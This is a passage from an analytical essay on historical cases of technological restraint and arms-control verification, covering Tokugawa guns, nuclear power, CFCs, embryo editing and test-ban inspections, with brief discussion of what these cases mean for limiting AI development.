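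### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous example of a country giving up a weapon is probably Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Maas lists it as a 250-year ban on firearms. In the popular version, the shoguns severely restricted guns to protect the samurai, whose status depended on the sword. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* repeats this account in a milder form. Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story well known in English and offered it as a lesson for the nuclear age.

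Historians of Japan no longer accept that the country gave up guns under the Tokugawa shogunate. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers for the civil wars. The shogunate controlled gunsmiths and licensed guns but never abolished them. Domains kept guns in their armouries, and samurai trained in gunnery schools. Both sides used guns in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. The historian David Howell, building on Japanese research into village records, showed in 2009 that farmers owned a great many guns, which they used to drive wild boar and deer from their crops. In some domains, villagers had more guns than the samurai did.

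The main change in Japan was that guns stopped improving. Japanese guns of 1800 were much like those of 1600, while European guns had changed a good deal. The most likely reason is that Japan had hardly any wars for two centuries. The Tokugawa had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad, so they had little reason to pay for better guns. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the domains hurried to buy modern rifles and artillery.

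This case therefore counts against the view that valuable technologies are often held back. Gun technology stood still without competition and moved quickly once competition returned. The case also shows that a list of candidate cases can include too many examples of restraint as well as too few.

### Cooling the planet with aerosols

Technologies with large civil value are a harder test. The research group AI Impacts collected cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on other people. Jeffrey Heninger wrote three case studies for the project. The first discussed here is *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming.

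Heninger looks at one method, in which aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. He puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country could afford this alone, but its net gain would be only around $10 billion a year because most of the benefit would go to other countries.

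No government has tried geoengineering, and Heninger traces this back to limits on research. Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published an article that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. But outdoor experiments remained blocked. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made public funding hard to get, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments, sometimes together with indigenous groups. In 2021, for example, Harvard researchers called off a balloon test in Sweden after the Saami Council objected, and they later gave up the project. Without experiments, nobody could measure the risks, so governments were unwilling to go ahead.

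The estimate of the benefit is the weak point of this argument. Heninger judges the risks of spraying to be much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but the experiments that were never done were meant to help settle that question. Spraying might shift rainfall, and if it stopped suddenly after some decades, the warming it had masked would arrive within a few years. A government that holds back for these reasons may be acting in its own interest.

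The restraint has also weakened since Heninger wrote. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) report growing interest in geoengineering as warming worsens, and warn that it could create new ecological and security threats. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments, and a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop particles for the stratosphere. Some American states, however, have banned geoengineering.

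### Nuclear power

Nuclear power works. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it, after a plan the government began in the 1970s without debate in parliament. Other rich countries had the same technology but turned against it.

In Italy, between 70 and 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions in a 1987 referendum, held after the Chernobyl disaster. By 1990 the country had closed all four of its plants. When a later government planned new ones, 94 per cent voted against the plan in 2011, just after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government ordered a full phase-out in response to Fukushima and the protests that followed, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and did $1.8 billion of climate damage.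 By the same estimate, air pollution from the replacement plants killed 1,100 people a year, while the closures avoided waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion.

The United States never decided to give up nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, and utilities stopped ordering new ones. Heninger is unsure whether activists planned this or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built a plant.

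Heninger estimates the American loss by supposing that nuclear plants supplied another fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If they replaced coal and saved $20 per megawatt-hour, the direct saving would be $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. But natural gas has been replacing American coal. If nuclear plants replaced gas instead, he finds, there would be almost no direct saving and about 2,000 fewer deaths a year. His figures also assume that American builders could cut their costs by about three quarters, to South Korean levels.

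The objection that a technology cost too much is hard to assess here, because rules accounted for part of the cost. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, adds that new technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. Nuclear plants got cheaper until about 1970. After that, American builders completed fewer plants and had fewer chances to learn, so restrictions on use also held back development. Costs also rose in France, though more slowly, so American rules can't be the whole explanation.

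Nuclear power is one of the best examples for the view that restraint is common. Germany and Italy gave up a working technology at real expense while neighbouring France relied on it. They could do this partly because a country without reactors can buy electricity from France, or burn gas, without falling under French control. The harm is spread across many people through higher electricity bills and illness from air pollution.

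Competition may now be loosening restrictions on nuclear power. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to power AI, in what they call an AI arms race. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered American regulators to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That year, Italy's government also approved a draft law to bring back nuclear power.

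### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary late-stage trial, researchers have to wait for thousands of people to catch the disease by chance. A challenge trial needs far fewer people and can finish in about two months.

Challenge trials are legal but rare. About 30 begin each year, roughly 2 per cent of all infectious-disease trials, according to PharmaVoice. In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards must approve them. Congress created the boards in 1974 after several scandals, including one in which researchers gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children. AI Impacts argues that the boards have lopsided incentives, because a board may become notorious for approving a harmful study but hardly anyone blames it for blocking a useful one.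 Researchers also cannot appeal a board's decision.

Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by two months. If the pandemic had then ended two months earlier, the United States alone would have avoided $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion in losses and about 100,000 deaths. A second method, which compares deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, gives an estimate of only 20,000 deaths avoided.

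The two-month estimate is doubtful. Heninger assumes that researchers could have been ready by July 2020, when the large ordinary trials began. But he also reports that the preparations, such as growing a suitable strain of the virus and finding a safe dose, take at least eight months. Researchers who started in March 2020 would have been ready in November at the earliest, the month Pfizer published its results. He mentions a faster plan, exposing volunteers directly to sick people, but calls it very speculative.

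Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, concludes that a standard trial could begin and end sooner than a challenge study. The American government was paying for ordinary trials and early manufacturing on a huge scale, and the virus was spreading so widely that those trials finished quickly. Johnson & Johnson and the US National Institutes of Health both prepared challenge studies but never ran them. A British group infected its first volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Ordinary trials were therefore probably no slower than challenge studies for Covid-19. The argument that restraint delays valuable technology is stronger for diseases that spread less, where an ordinary trial can take years.

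Korzekwa points out that in all three studies it isn't clear who could have collected the money. Pfizer might have sold about as many doses if its vaccine had come two months sooner, and no utility gets paid when its reactor prevents lung disease. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

It also limits what they can show about races. When most of a technology's benefit goes to the public, a country or firm that holds it back may lose a great deal without falling behind its rivals.

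### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, did earn money for the companies that sold them. From the 1930s manufacturers put them in refrigerators, and later in air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They were cheap, didn't catch fire and didn't poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

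AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs only as a plausible case that the group has not investigated, but the history is well documented. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010, with a few exemptions. Every UN member state has joined the protocol.

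Protecting the ozone layer looks at first like a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would want the others to protect it while its own factories kept using the cheaper chemical. Three things changed these incentives.

Some countries had good reason to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals whatever the others did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part.

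Substitutes also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, which were more expensive and would be harder for smaller competitors to make.

Finally, the treaty made staying out costly. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then exporting CFCs to them, and later importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would have kept a cheap chemical but lost most of its market. From 1991, a fund financed by rich countries covered poorer countries' extra costs of complying.

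The treaty's members have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it controls. According to a scientific assessment for the UN published in January 2023, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Some factories cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and they later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon after the discovery.

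This is the clearest success in the section, and it involved a technology that worked and that people everywhere already used. But governments gave up only a particular chemical, and their citizens lost very little of its benefit because refrigerators kept running. Where no substitute is available, people would have to give up much more under a similar treaty.

### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

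The lack of a rush is notable because scientists had the basic tools by then. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 96 countries with policies on the subject. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The United States restricts the practice indirectly. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to consider applications for clinical trials of the practice, and it renewed the rule for fiscal year 2026.

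In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Later that year, however, the American start-up Preventive said it had raised nearly $30 million from investors to study whether heritable editing could be safe, and at least two other companies were pursuing the same goal.

The objection that the technology doesn't work well enough is strong in the case of embryo editing. Editing can make unintended changes, or alter some cells of an embryo and miss others. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by having a clinic test several embryos and choose a healthy one, so the ban has so far deprived them of little. The ban would face a better test if editing became safe and could give children advantages that parents wanted and couldn't get by choosing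 among embryos. Then a country that allowed editing might attract patients from abroad, and other governments might worry about being left behind.

### Why Maas is cautious about AI

Maas doesn't expect AI to follow these examples easily. Governments and firms found it easier to drop a technology on their own when it needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. Stopping was also easier when a single institution controlled the project or the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, and no single agency could cancel the field as the American government cancelled Pluto.

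Korzekwa's doubt about who collects the benefits is weaker for AI too, because he expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create than the builder of a nuclear plant can. He also points out that inspectors can recognize a nuclear plant early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

Heninger is more hopeful. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he notes that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI supply chain, so regulators could focus on a small number of companies. He argues that ordinary regulation could hold back AI for decades without a world police state, as it held back American nuclear power. He also thinks it is much easier to stop people from inventing something than from copying it. In most of his historical examples,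 the technology was held back for about 50 years. He concedes that simple economic models predict very large gains for whoever adopts powerful AI; American utilities gave up far less when they stopped ordering reactors.

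## The view that a technology's features decide whether it can be limited

In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Over the next dozen years governments also discussed limits on aircraft and armies, but they agreed on none. The main powers distrusted each other in all of these talks, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the difference. People who think a technology's features decide the outcome explain it by how easily each weapon could be observed. A spy could see a battleship under construction, but had no easy way to tell whether an airliner factory was also preparing to build bombers.

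### Why a state may keep inspectors out

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when both would gain. The usual explanation is that each fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete, because a state could prove that it was not cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. But the inspectors would also learn other things, such as where the state's forces were weak, which a rival could use against it.

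In their model, one state, B, can build a new weapon, and another, A, wants to stop it. In each round, A either offers B a settlement of their disputes or takes some costly action, such as attacking B or building up its own forces. B decides whether to let inspectors in and whether to arm in secret. Arming costs B money and may take several rounds to succeed. A may notice it, and is more likely to if B has let inspectors in. Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and arms. A then tolerates this, arms in response or attacks, so the two states pay for weapons or a war that a deal would have prevented.

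For a deal to work, A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B has no reason to try. In a simplified version of the model, B gains 3 points from arming secretly if A misses it and loses 2 points if A finds out. If A finds out with probability *q*, B can expect to gain 3(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 3 − 5*q*, from cheating. This expected gain falls to zero when *q* reaches 60 per cent. The two states can make a deal without inspectors if A's satellites and spies already detect cheating that often; otherwise, B has to let inspectors in.

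But B can safely reveal only so much. Past a certain point, A would know enough about B's defences to gain more by breaking the deal and attacking than by keeping it, and B has no reason to trust a promise that A won't. If B can safely allow inspections that give A up to a 75 per cent chance of catching B cheating, any scheme with a 60 to 75 per cent chance of detection will work. If B's safe limit is only 50 per cent, no scheme will satisfy both states, even though both would prefer a deal.

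Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon was. With good enough inspections, A would find out at once if B armed and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

The terms of a deal affect how much inspectors need to see. A limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less checking than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance of power less. Inspectors can check a ban on producing the explosive material for a bomb by visiting a few large plants, which are often civilian. Checking a ban on turning that material into bombs might require visits to many military bases, where inspectors could also see a great deal unrelated to the ban.

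### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein blocked weapons inspections to protect himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The inspectors had good reason to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also had good reason to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes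 and keeping him safe. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to sites of this kind.

There is good evidence that Saddam was afraid, including captured recordings of him and his officials discussing the danger. Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that the two countries would have avoided war if inspections had carried no such risk, is harder to accept. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, and they visited presidential palaces, but the United States invaded four months later. Inspections may never satisfy a government that wants to remove another. In their model, each side also knows what the other has at stake, but senior American officials mostly failed to see why the inspections frightened Saddam.

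### Battleships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties agreed not to start any for ten years.

The treaty did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and its armour and guns set it apart from a merchant ship. In 1932 the British Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought they would soon notice a large one.

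Governments could count battleships from outside a shipyard, so they never had to let inspectors in. This mattered because navies relied on ships for almost everything they did and merchant fleets carried most of the world's trade. Inspectors inside a shipyard could have learned about many vessels that the treaty did not cover.

Governments could not count military aircraft in the same way. Factories that built civil aircraft could switch to military ones, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly from trained reserves. France insisted on inspections because it wanted to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain refused them, partly because its own stocks had run very low, a shortage that the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and inspections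 might have shown the French how little that promise was worth. American officials worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

The naval treaty held for more than a decade, but it pushed competition towards smaller ships. It allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons and did not limit their number, so the powers began building cruisers up to that size. Italy and Japan built some that were over the limit. Battleships were still easy to count when Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, but its government no longer wanted the limits.

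### Mobile missiles in the Cold War

American and Soviet officials understood the risks of inspection early. In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Most of the agreements the two countries later reached covered weapons that each side could count without the other's help.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was an exception. The missiles it banned were fairly small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could easily lose track of them. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and almost anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

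When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans devised a narrower scheme, with continuous inspection of only one missile factory. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The scheme gave the Soviet Union more chances to cheat, but both sides found it acceptable.

The new scheme was only part of the change. Although the missiles were the same, Soviet political leaders also decided that inspections posed less risk to the country than they had thought, because their generals had been resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

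Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms competitions in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the estimate does not measure how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

### Two features and four combinations

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two features to identify which weapons make inspection most necessary and which make it most dangerous.

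Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civil use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civil versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Warships score high, while biotechnology scores low because the same microbes and equipment can be used for medicine or war.

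Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector would see beyond the thing inspected. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by a technology's range of uses and its cost, since people find more uses for cheap technologies. Nuclear technology is very important but has low integration, because governments keep it in a few separate places. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

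Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 weapon technologies. They split five of the technologies into two periods each because their features had changed, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell from civil use** | Long-range missiles since 1970; space technology until 1970. *Agreements in 2 of 2 cases* | Warships; aircraft; tanks; drones until 2006. *Agreements in 16 of 16 cases* |
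| **Military use hard to tell from civil use** | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons; long-range missiles until 1970. *Agreements in 3 of 6 cases* | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; space technology, including anti-satellite weapons, since 1970. *Agreements in 1 of 5 cases* |

They expected the best prospects for agreement in the top left, where governments need few inspections and risk little from them. They called the bottom right a "dead zone", because governments there need close inspections but can't safely allow them. They expected agreements in the other two boxes to be possible but harder to reach.

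Long-range missiles moved from the bottom left to the top left. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets for satellites and nuclear missiles, and launched them from similar pads. When the United States proposed to freeze missile numbers in 1964, it wanted to inspect civil as well as military sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known launch centres. The two countries then agreed in 1972 to limit missiles without inspections.

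Coe and Vaynman instead attribute this success to American satellites, which had become good enough to count Soviet missiles. They also mention that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, a disadvantage it had overcome by 1972. All three things changed between the two sets of talks, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

Space technology, by contrast, became harder to limit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but provided no inspections to check for them, and American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it very hard to hide such a weapon. By the late 1970s spacecraft could approach and dock with satellites, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable it. Armies and businesses had also come to depend on satellites for many purposes. In talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators at one point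 wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The superpowers held three rounds of these talks between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed.

Drones became harder to limit once civilians had them. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence. Before then, almost all drones were military. A group of governments agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of large drones, but by 2012 those restrictions covered only 7 per cent of drone systems.

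Cyber weapons are even harder to limit, because companies use similar software to test their own security. American and Russian delegations discussed a ban in 1996, and Russia later proposed disarmament treaties for cyberspace at the United Nations, but the United States opposed them. UN members agreed on some rules for state hacking in 2021, but the rules are not binding and nobody checks compliance.

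### How much the 29 cases prove

Of the two features, how easily outsiders can tell military use from civil use matters more. Governments reached an agreement in all 18 cases where this was easy, but in only 4 of the other 11. The difference is still large without three agreements that the winners of wars imposed on the losers.

The evidence on integration is much weaker. Among technologies whose military use was hard to recognize, governments reached agreements on 3 of the 6 with few uses and 1 of the 5 with many. If integration made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in three. The one agreement on a technology with many uses is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

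Integration may affect how governments check an agreement more than whether they reach one. In the cases in the top-right box of the table, governments mostly relied on their own intelligence gathering or limited where and when inspectors could go. Defeated countries had less choice about inspections. After the First World War, Allied inspectors searched German factories, many of which could make both civil and military goods, but the firm Rheinmetall still produced artillery under cover of railway work.

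The counts also depend on what qualifies as an agreement and which periods it is counted in. The drone export restrictions qualify, although they didn't limit how many drones their members could build. Vaynman and Volpe count these restrictions and the Outer Space Treaty only in the periods when governments adopted them, although both remained in force after the technologies moved into the dead zone. Counting them in both periods would raise the dead zone's share from 1 in 5 to 3 in 5.

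Vaynman and Volpe rated 23 of their cases as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. They found none that contradicted it, partly because the theory predicts only "modest" prospects in two of the four boxes, which fits both success and failure. For example, the agreement on nuclear technology and the failed talks on early missiles are in the same box, and both count as strong support.

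Vaynman and Volpe avoided one bias towards their own theory by leaving out components and supporting technologies such as engines, computer chips and electricity. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and had no agreement limiting them. That would have seemed to support the theory, even though governments had little reason to limit these technologies in the first place.

Governments may also be able to limit what others do with a technology when they can't limit who has it. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and more than thirty countries later made the same promise. These countries can still keep the missiles, but a destructive test scatters debris that others can track, so they can detect a violation without inspecting any spacecraft.

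### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests show that being more certain of compliance can require inspections inside a country. Governments could detect tests in the air, in space and under water from outside a country's territory. Underground tests were harder to identify because the seismographs of the time could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

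The United States had suggested 20 inspections a year when the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had suggested two to four. President Kennedy replied that Dean had said eight to ten, which was fewer than the 12 to 20 the United States had previously wanted (Kennedy 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

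To show what was at stake, suppose that each inspection had a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden test, whatever the other inspections found. Three inspections would have a 66 per cent chance of finding the test (1 − 0.7³), and seven would have a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁷).

The Soviet Union would have had to admit more than twice as many foreign teams to gain those 26 percentage points. Each extra visit would also have raised the chance of finding a test by less than the one before, with the fourth adding ten points and the seventh less than four. But the seventh team could have seen as many secrets as the fourth.

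The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and relied partly on secrecy to protect them. Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. American officials privately took this worry seriously, acknowledging in a top-secret 1963 paper, which Coe and Vaynman quote, that access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and so help the United States attack Soviet nuclear forces. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors were travelling. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur near a secret military site, but said only that the two sides could probably work something out.

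The difference between three and seven inspections a year looks smaller over a longer period. A government developing a new weapon would probably want to test it more than once. If it kept testing for two years, three inspections a year would have an 88 per cent chance of catching it, on the same assumption, and seven would have a 99 per cent chance. In ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, one American who took part in the talks remembered wanting inspections "to be foolproof", but neither number could have achieved that. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

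The two sides looked for a compromise. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. But on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three. Ten days later negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground tests and so removed the need for inspectors. The United States began preparing for larger underground tests in August, the month it signed the treaty.

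The treaty's contents fit the view that features decide, because the parties banned the tests they could detect from outside and permitted the ones they could not. Its timing fits less well, because the United States and Britain had drafted almost the same treaty in August 1962, and tests did not become much easier to detect over the following year. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments that October. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American negotiator Averell Harriman also thought that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China.

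### When the politics change and the weapons do not

Vaynman and Volpe ask what difference a technology's features make if everything else, including politics, stays the same. They do not claim that those features alone decide whether it can be limited, and in practice politics rarely stays the same. Missile silos are as easy to see from space as they were in 1972, but the United States and Russia still let New START lapse. The United States also accused Russia of deploying a missile banned by the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Russia denied. American intelligence believed it had detected the violation, but the treaty still ended in 2019.

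Governments can also change how much an inspection reveals. They can use neutral inspectors, as they do for nuclear power, or sensors that check for only one thing. They could even give up some civil uses of a technology to make the military ones easier to detect. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s could have limited motorized armies by banning all motor vehicles, though no government would have accepted such a ban. Better monitoring technology does not always help, because tools that detect more cheating may also expose more secrets. Daley expects this problem in monitoring AI training.

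Many historians blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control, especially the American politicians who demanded stricter inspections than the Soviet Union would accept. Coe and Vaynman answer that these demands were an obstacle only because inspections were dangerous. If inspections had been harmless, both governments could have accepted whatever the most suspicious politicians wanted. This reasoning holds for people who sincerely fear cheating, but not for those who oppose any limit and use the risk of cheating as an argument, since they can always demand more inspections.

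Vaynman's later work, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role. It argues that rivals often reach agreements when domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, makes one of them harder to predict. The terms depend on how the rivals dealt with each other before. Those that had relied on informal understandings write them down as a precaution and add only light monitoring, while those that had expected each other to cheat may take a calculated risk on an agreement but want intensive inspections.

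The treaty on intermediate-range missiles seems to fit the second pattern. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and within three years the United States and the Soviet Union, which had long suspected each other of cheating, agreed to some of the most intrusive inspections of the Cold War. The features of the missiles help explain why the treaty needed inspectors, but not why the Soviet Union became willing to admit them. Domestic upheaval can also end agreements, as in the 1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon their naval limits.

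## The view that the contest is over who adopts a technology best

Vaynman and Volpe left electricity out of their count because governments never had much reason to limit it. Governments also had little reason to race for it, since any country could buy a generator. The countries that gained most were those whose factories, railways and armed forces learned to use electricity widely. People who hold the fourth view think many important technologies are like this, and that a government that tries to win a race for one, or to ban it, is focusing on the wrong problem.

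Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) set three tests that such a technology must pass. It must keep improving, have many different uses in many industries, and gain value as people improve other technologies to go with it. Screws fail the second test, because almost every industry uses them but only to fasten things together. Aircraft engines also have too few uses to qualify.

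### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has used this idea to build a theory of why some countries overtake others. He developed it in opposition to the older theory of leading sectors, which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton or steel. The country's firms invent first and earn high profits abroad until foreign firms catch up. A government that believes this will want its firms to invent first and will try to stop rivals from copying them.

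The central claim of Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), according to Wellisz's review *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), is that spreading general-purpose technologies across many sectors drives long-run growth and determines which nations rise. This spread, or diffusion, takes decades, so a country that starts second has time to overtake. To do so, it needs large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to one industry after another, which matters more than having the most brilliant inventors.

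| Period | New industries that stood out | What Ding thinks mattered more | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780–1840 | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery in many trades | Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands |
| 1870–1914 | Chemicals, steel, electrical equipment | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain; Germany did not catch the United States |
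| 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics, computer chips | Computers across the whole economy | Japan did not overtake the United States |

In the first period, France had scientists and engineers at least as good as Britain's, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. In the second period, German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and German universities led in chemistry. American manufacturers used specialized machine tools to make guns, sewing machines and bicycles from identical parts. Technical schools taught these methods, and engineers agreed on standard screw sizes, so techniques could spread easily from one industry to another.

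By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips, but Japan's economy as a whole did not go on to overtake America's, though many Americans had expected it to. Ding and Dafoe cite research showing that the United States gained more productivity from computers than its industrial rivals did, partly because its universities were quicker to teach the new skills.

Ding tests the two theories against each period. He checks whether the gains came early or late, whether productivity grew in a few industries or in many, and whether the winner led in inventing the technology or in spreading it. Japan is his most useful case, because it led in the glamorous industries but did not overtake the United States. However, Japan also had about half as many people as the United States, and its stock and property markets crashed at the start of the 1990s, which could also help explain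 the outcome. Britain led in both cotton and machinery, so the British case does less to distinguish the theories. Ding's theory is plausible but far from proved, because it rests on only three periods and historians choose the decisive technology in hindsight.

Even if Ding is right, a country can lose badly by adopting a technology late. Scharre's figures in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* show output per person more than doubling in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. Germany industrialized after Britain and did well, but Russia had barely begun. From 1790 to 1900, China's share of the world's manufacturing fell from about a third to 6 per cent.

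Ding applies the theory to the current rivalry over AI. He argued in an interview with The Wire China that political leaders were fixating on the wrong things and that the United States was better than China at spreading important technologies.

### How American factories went electric

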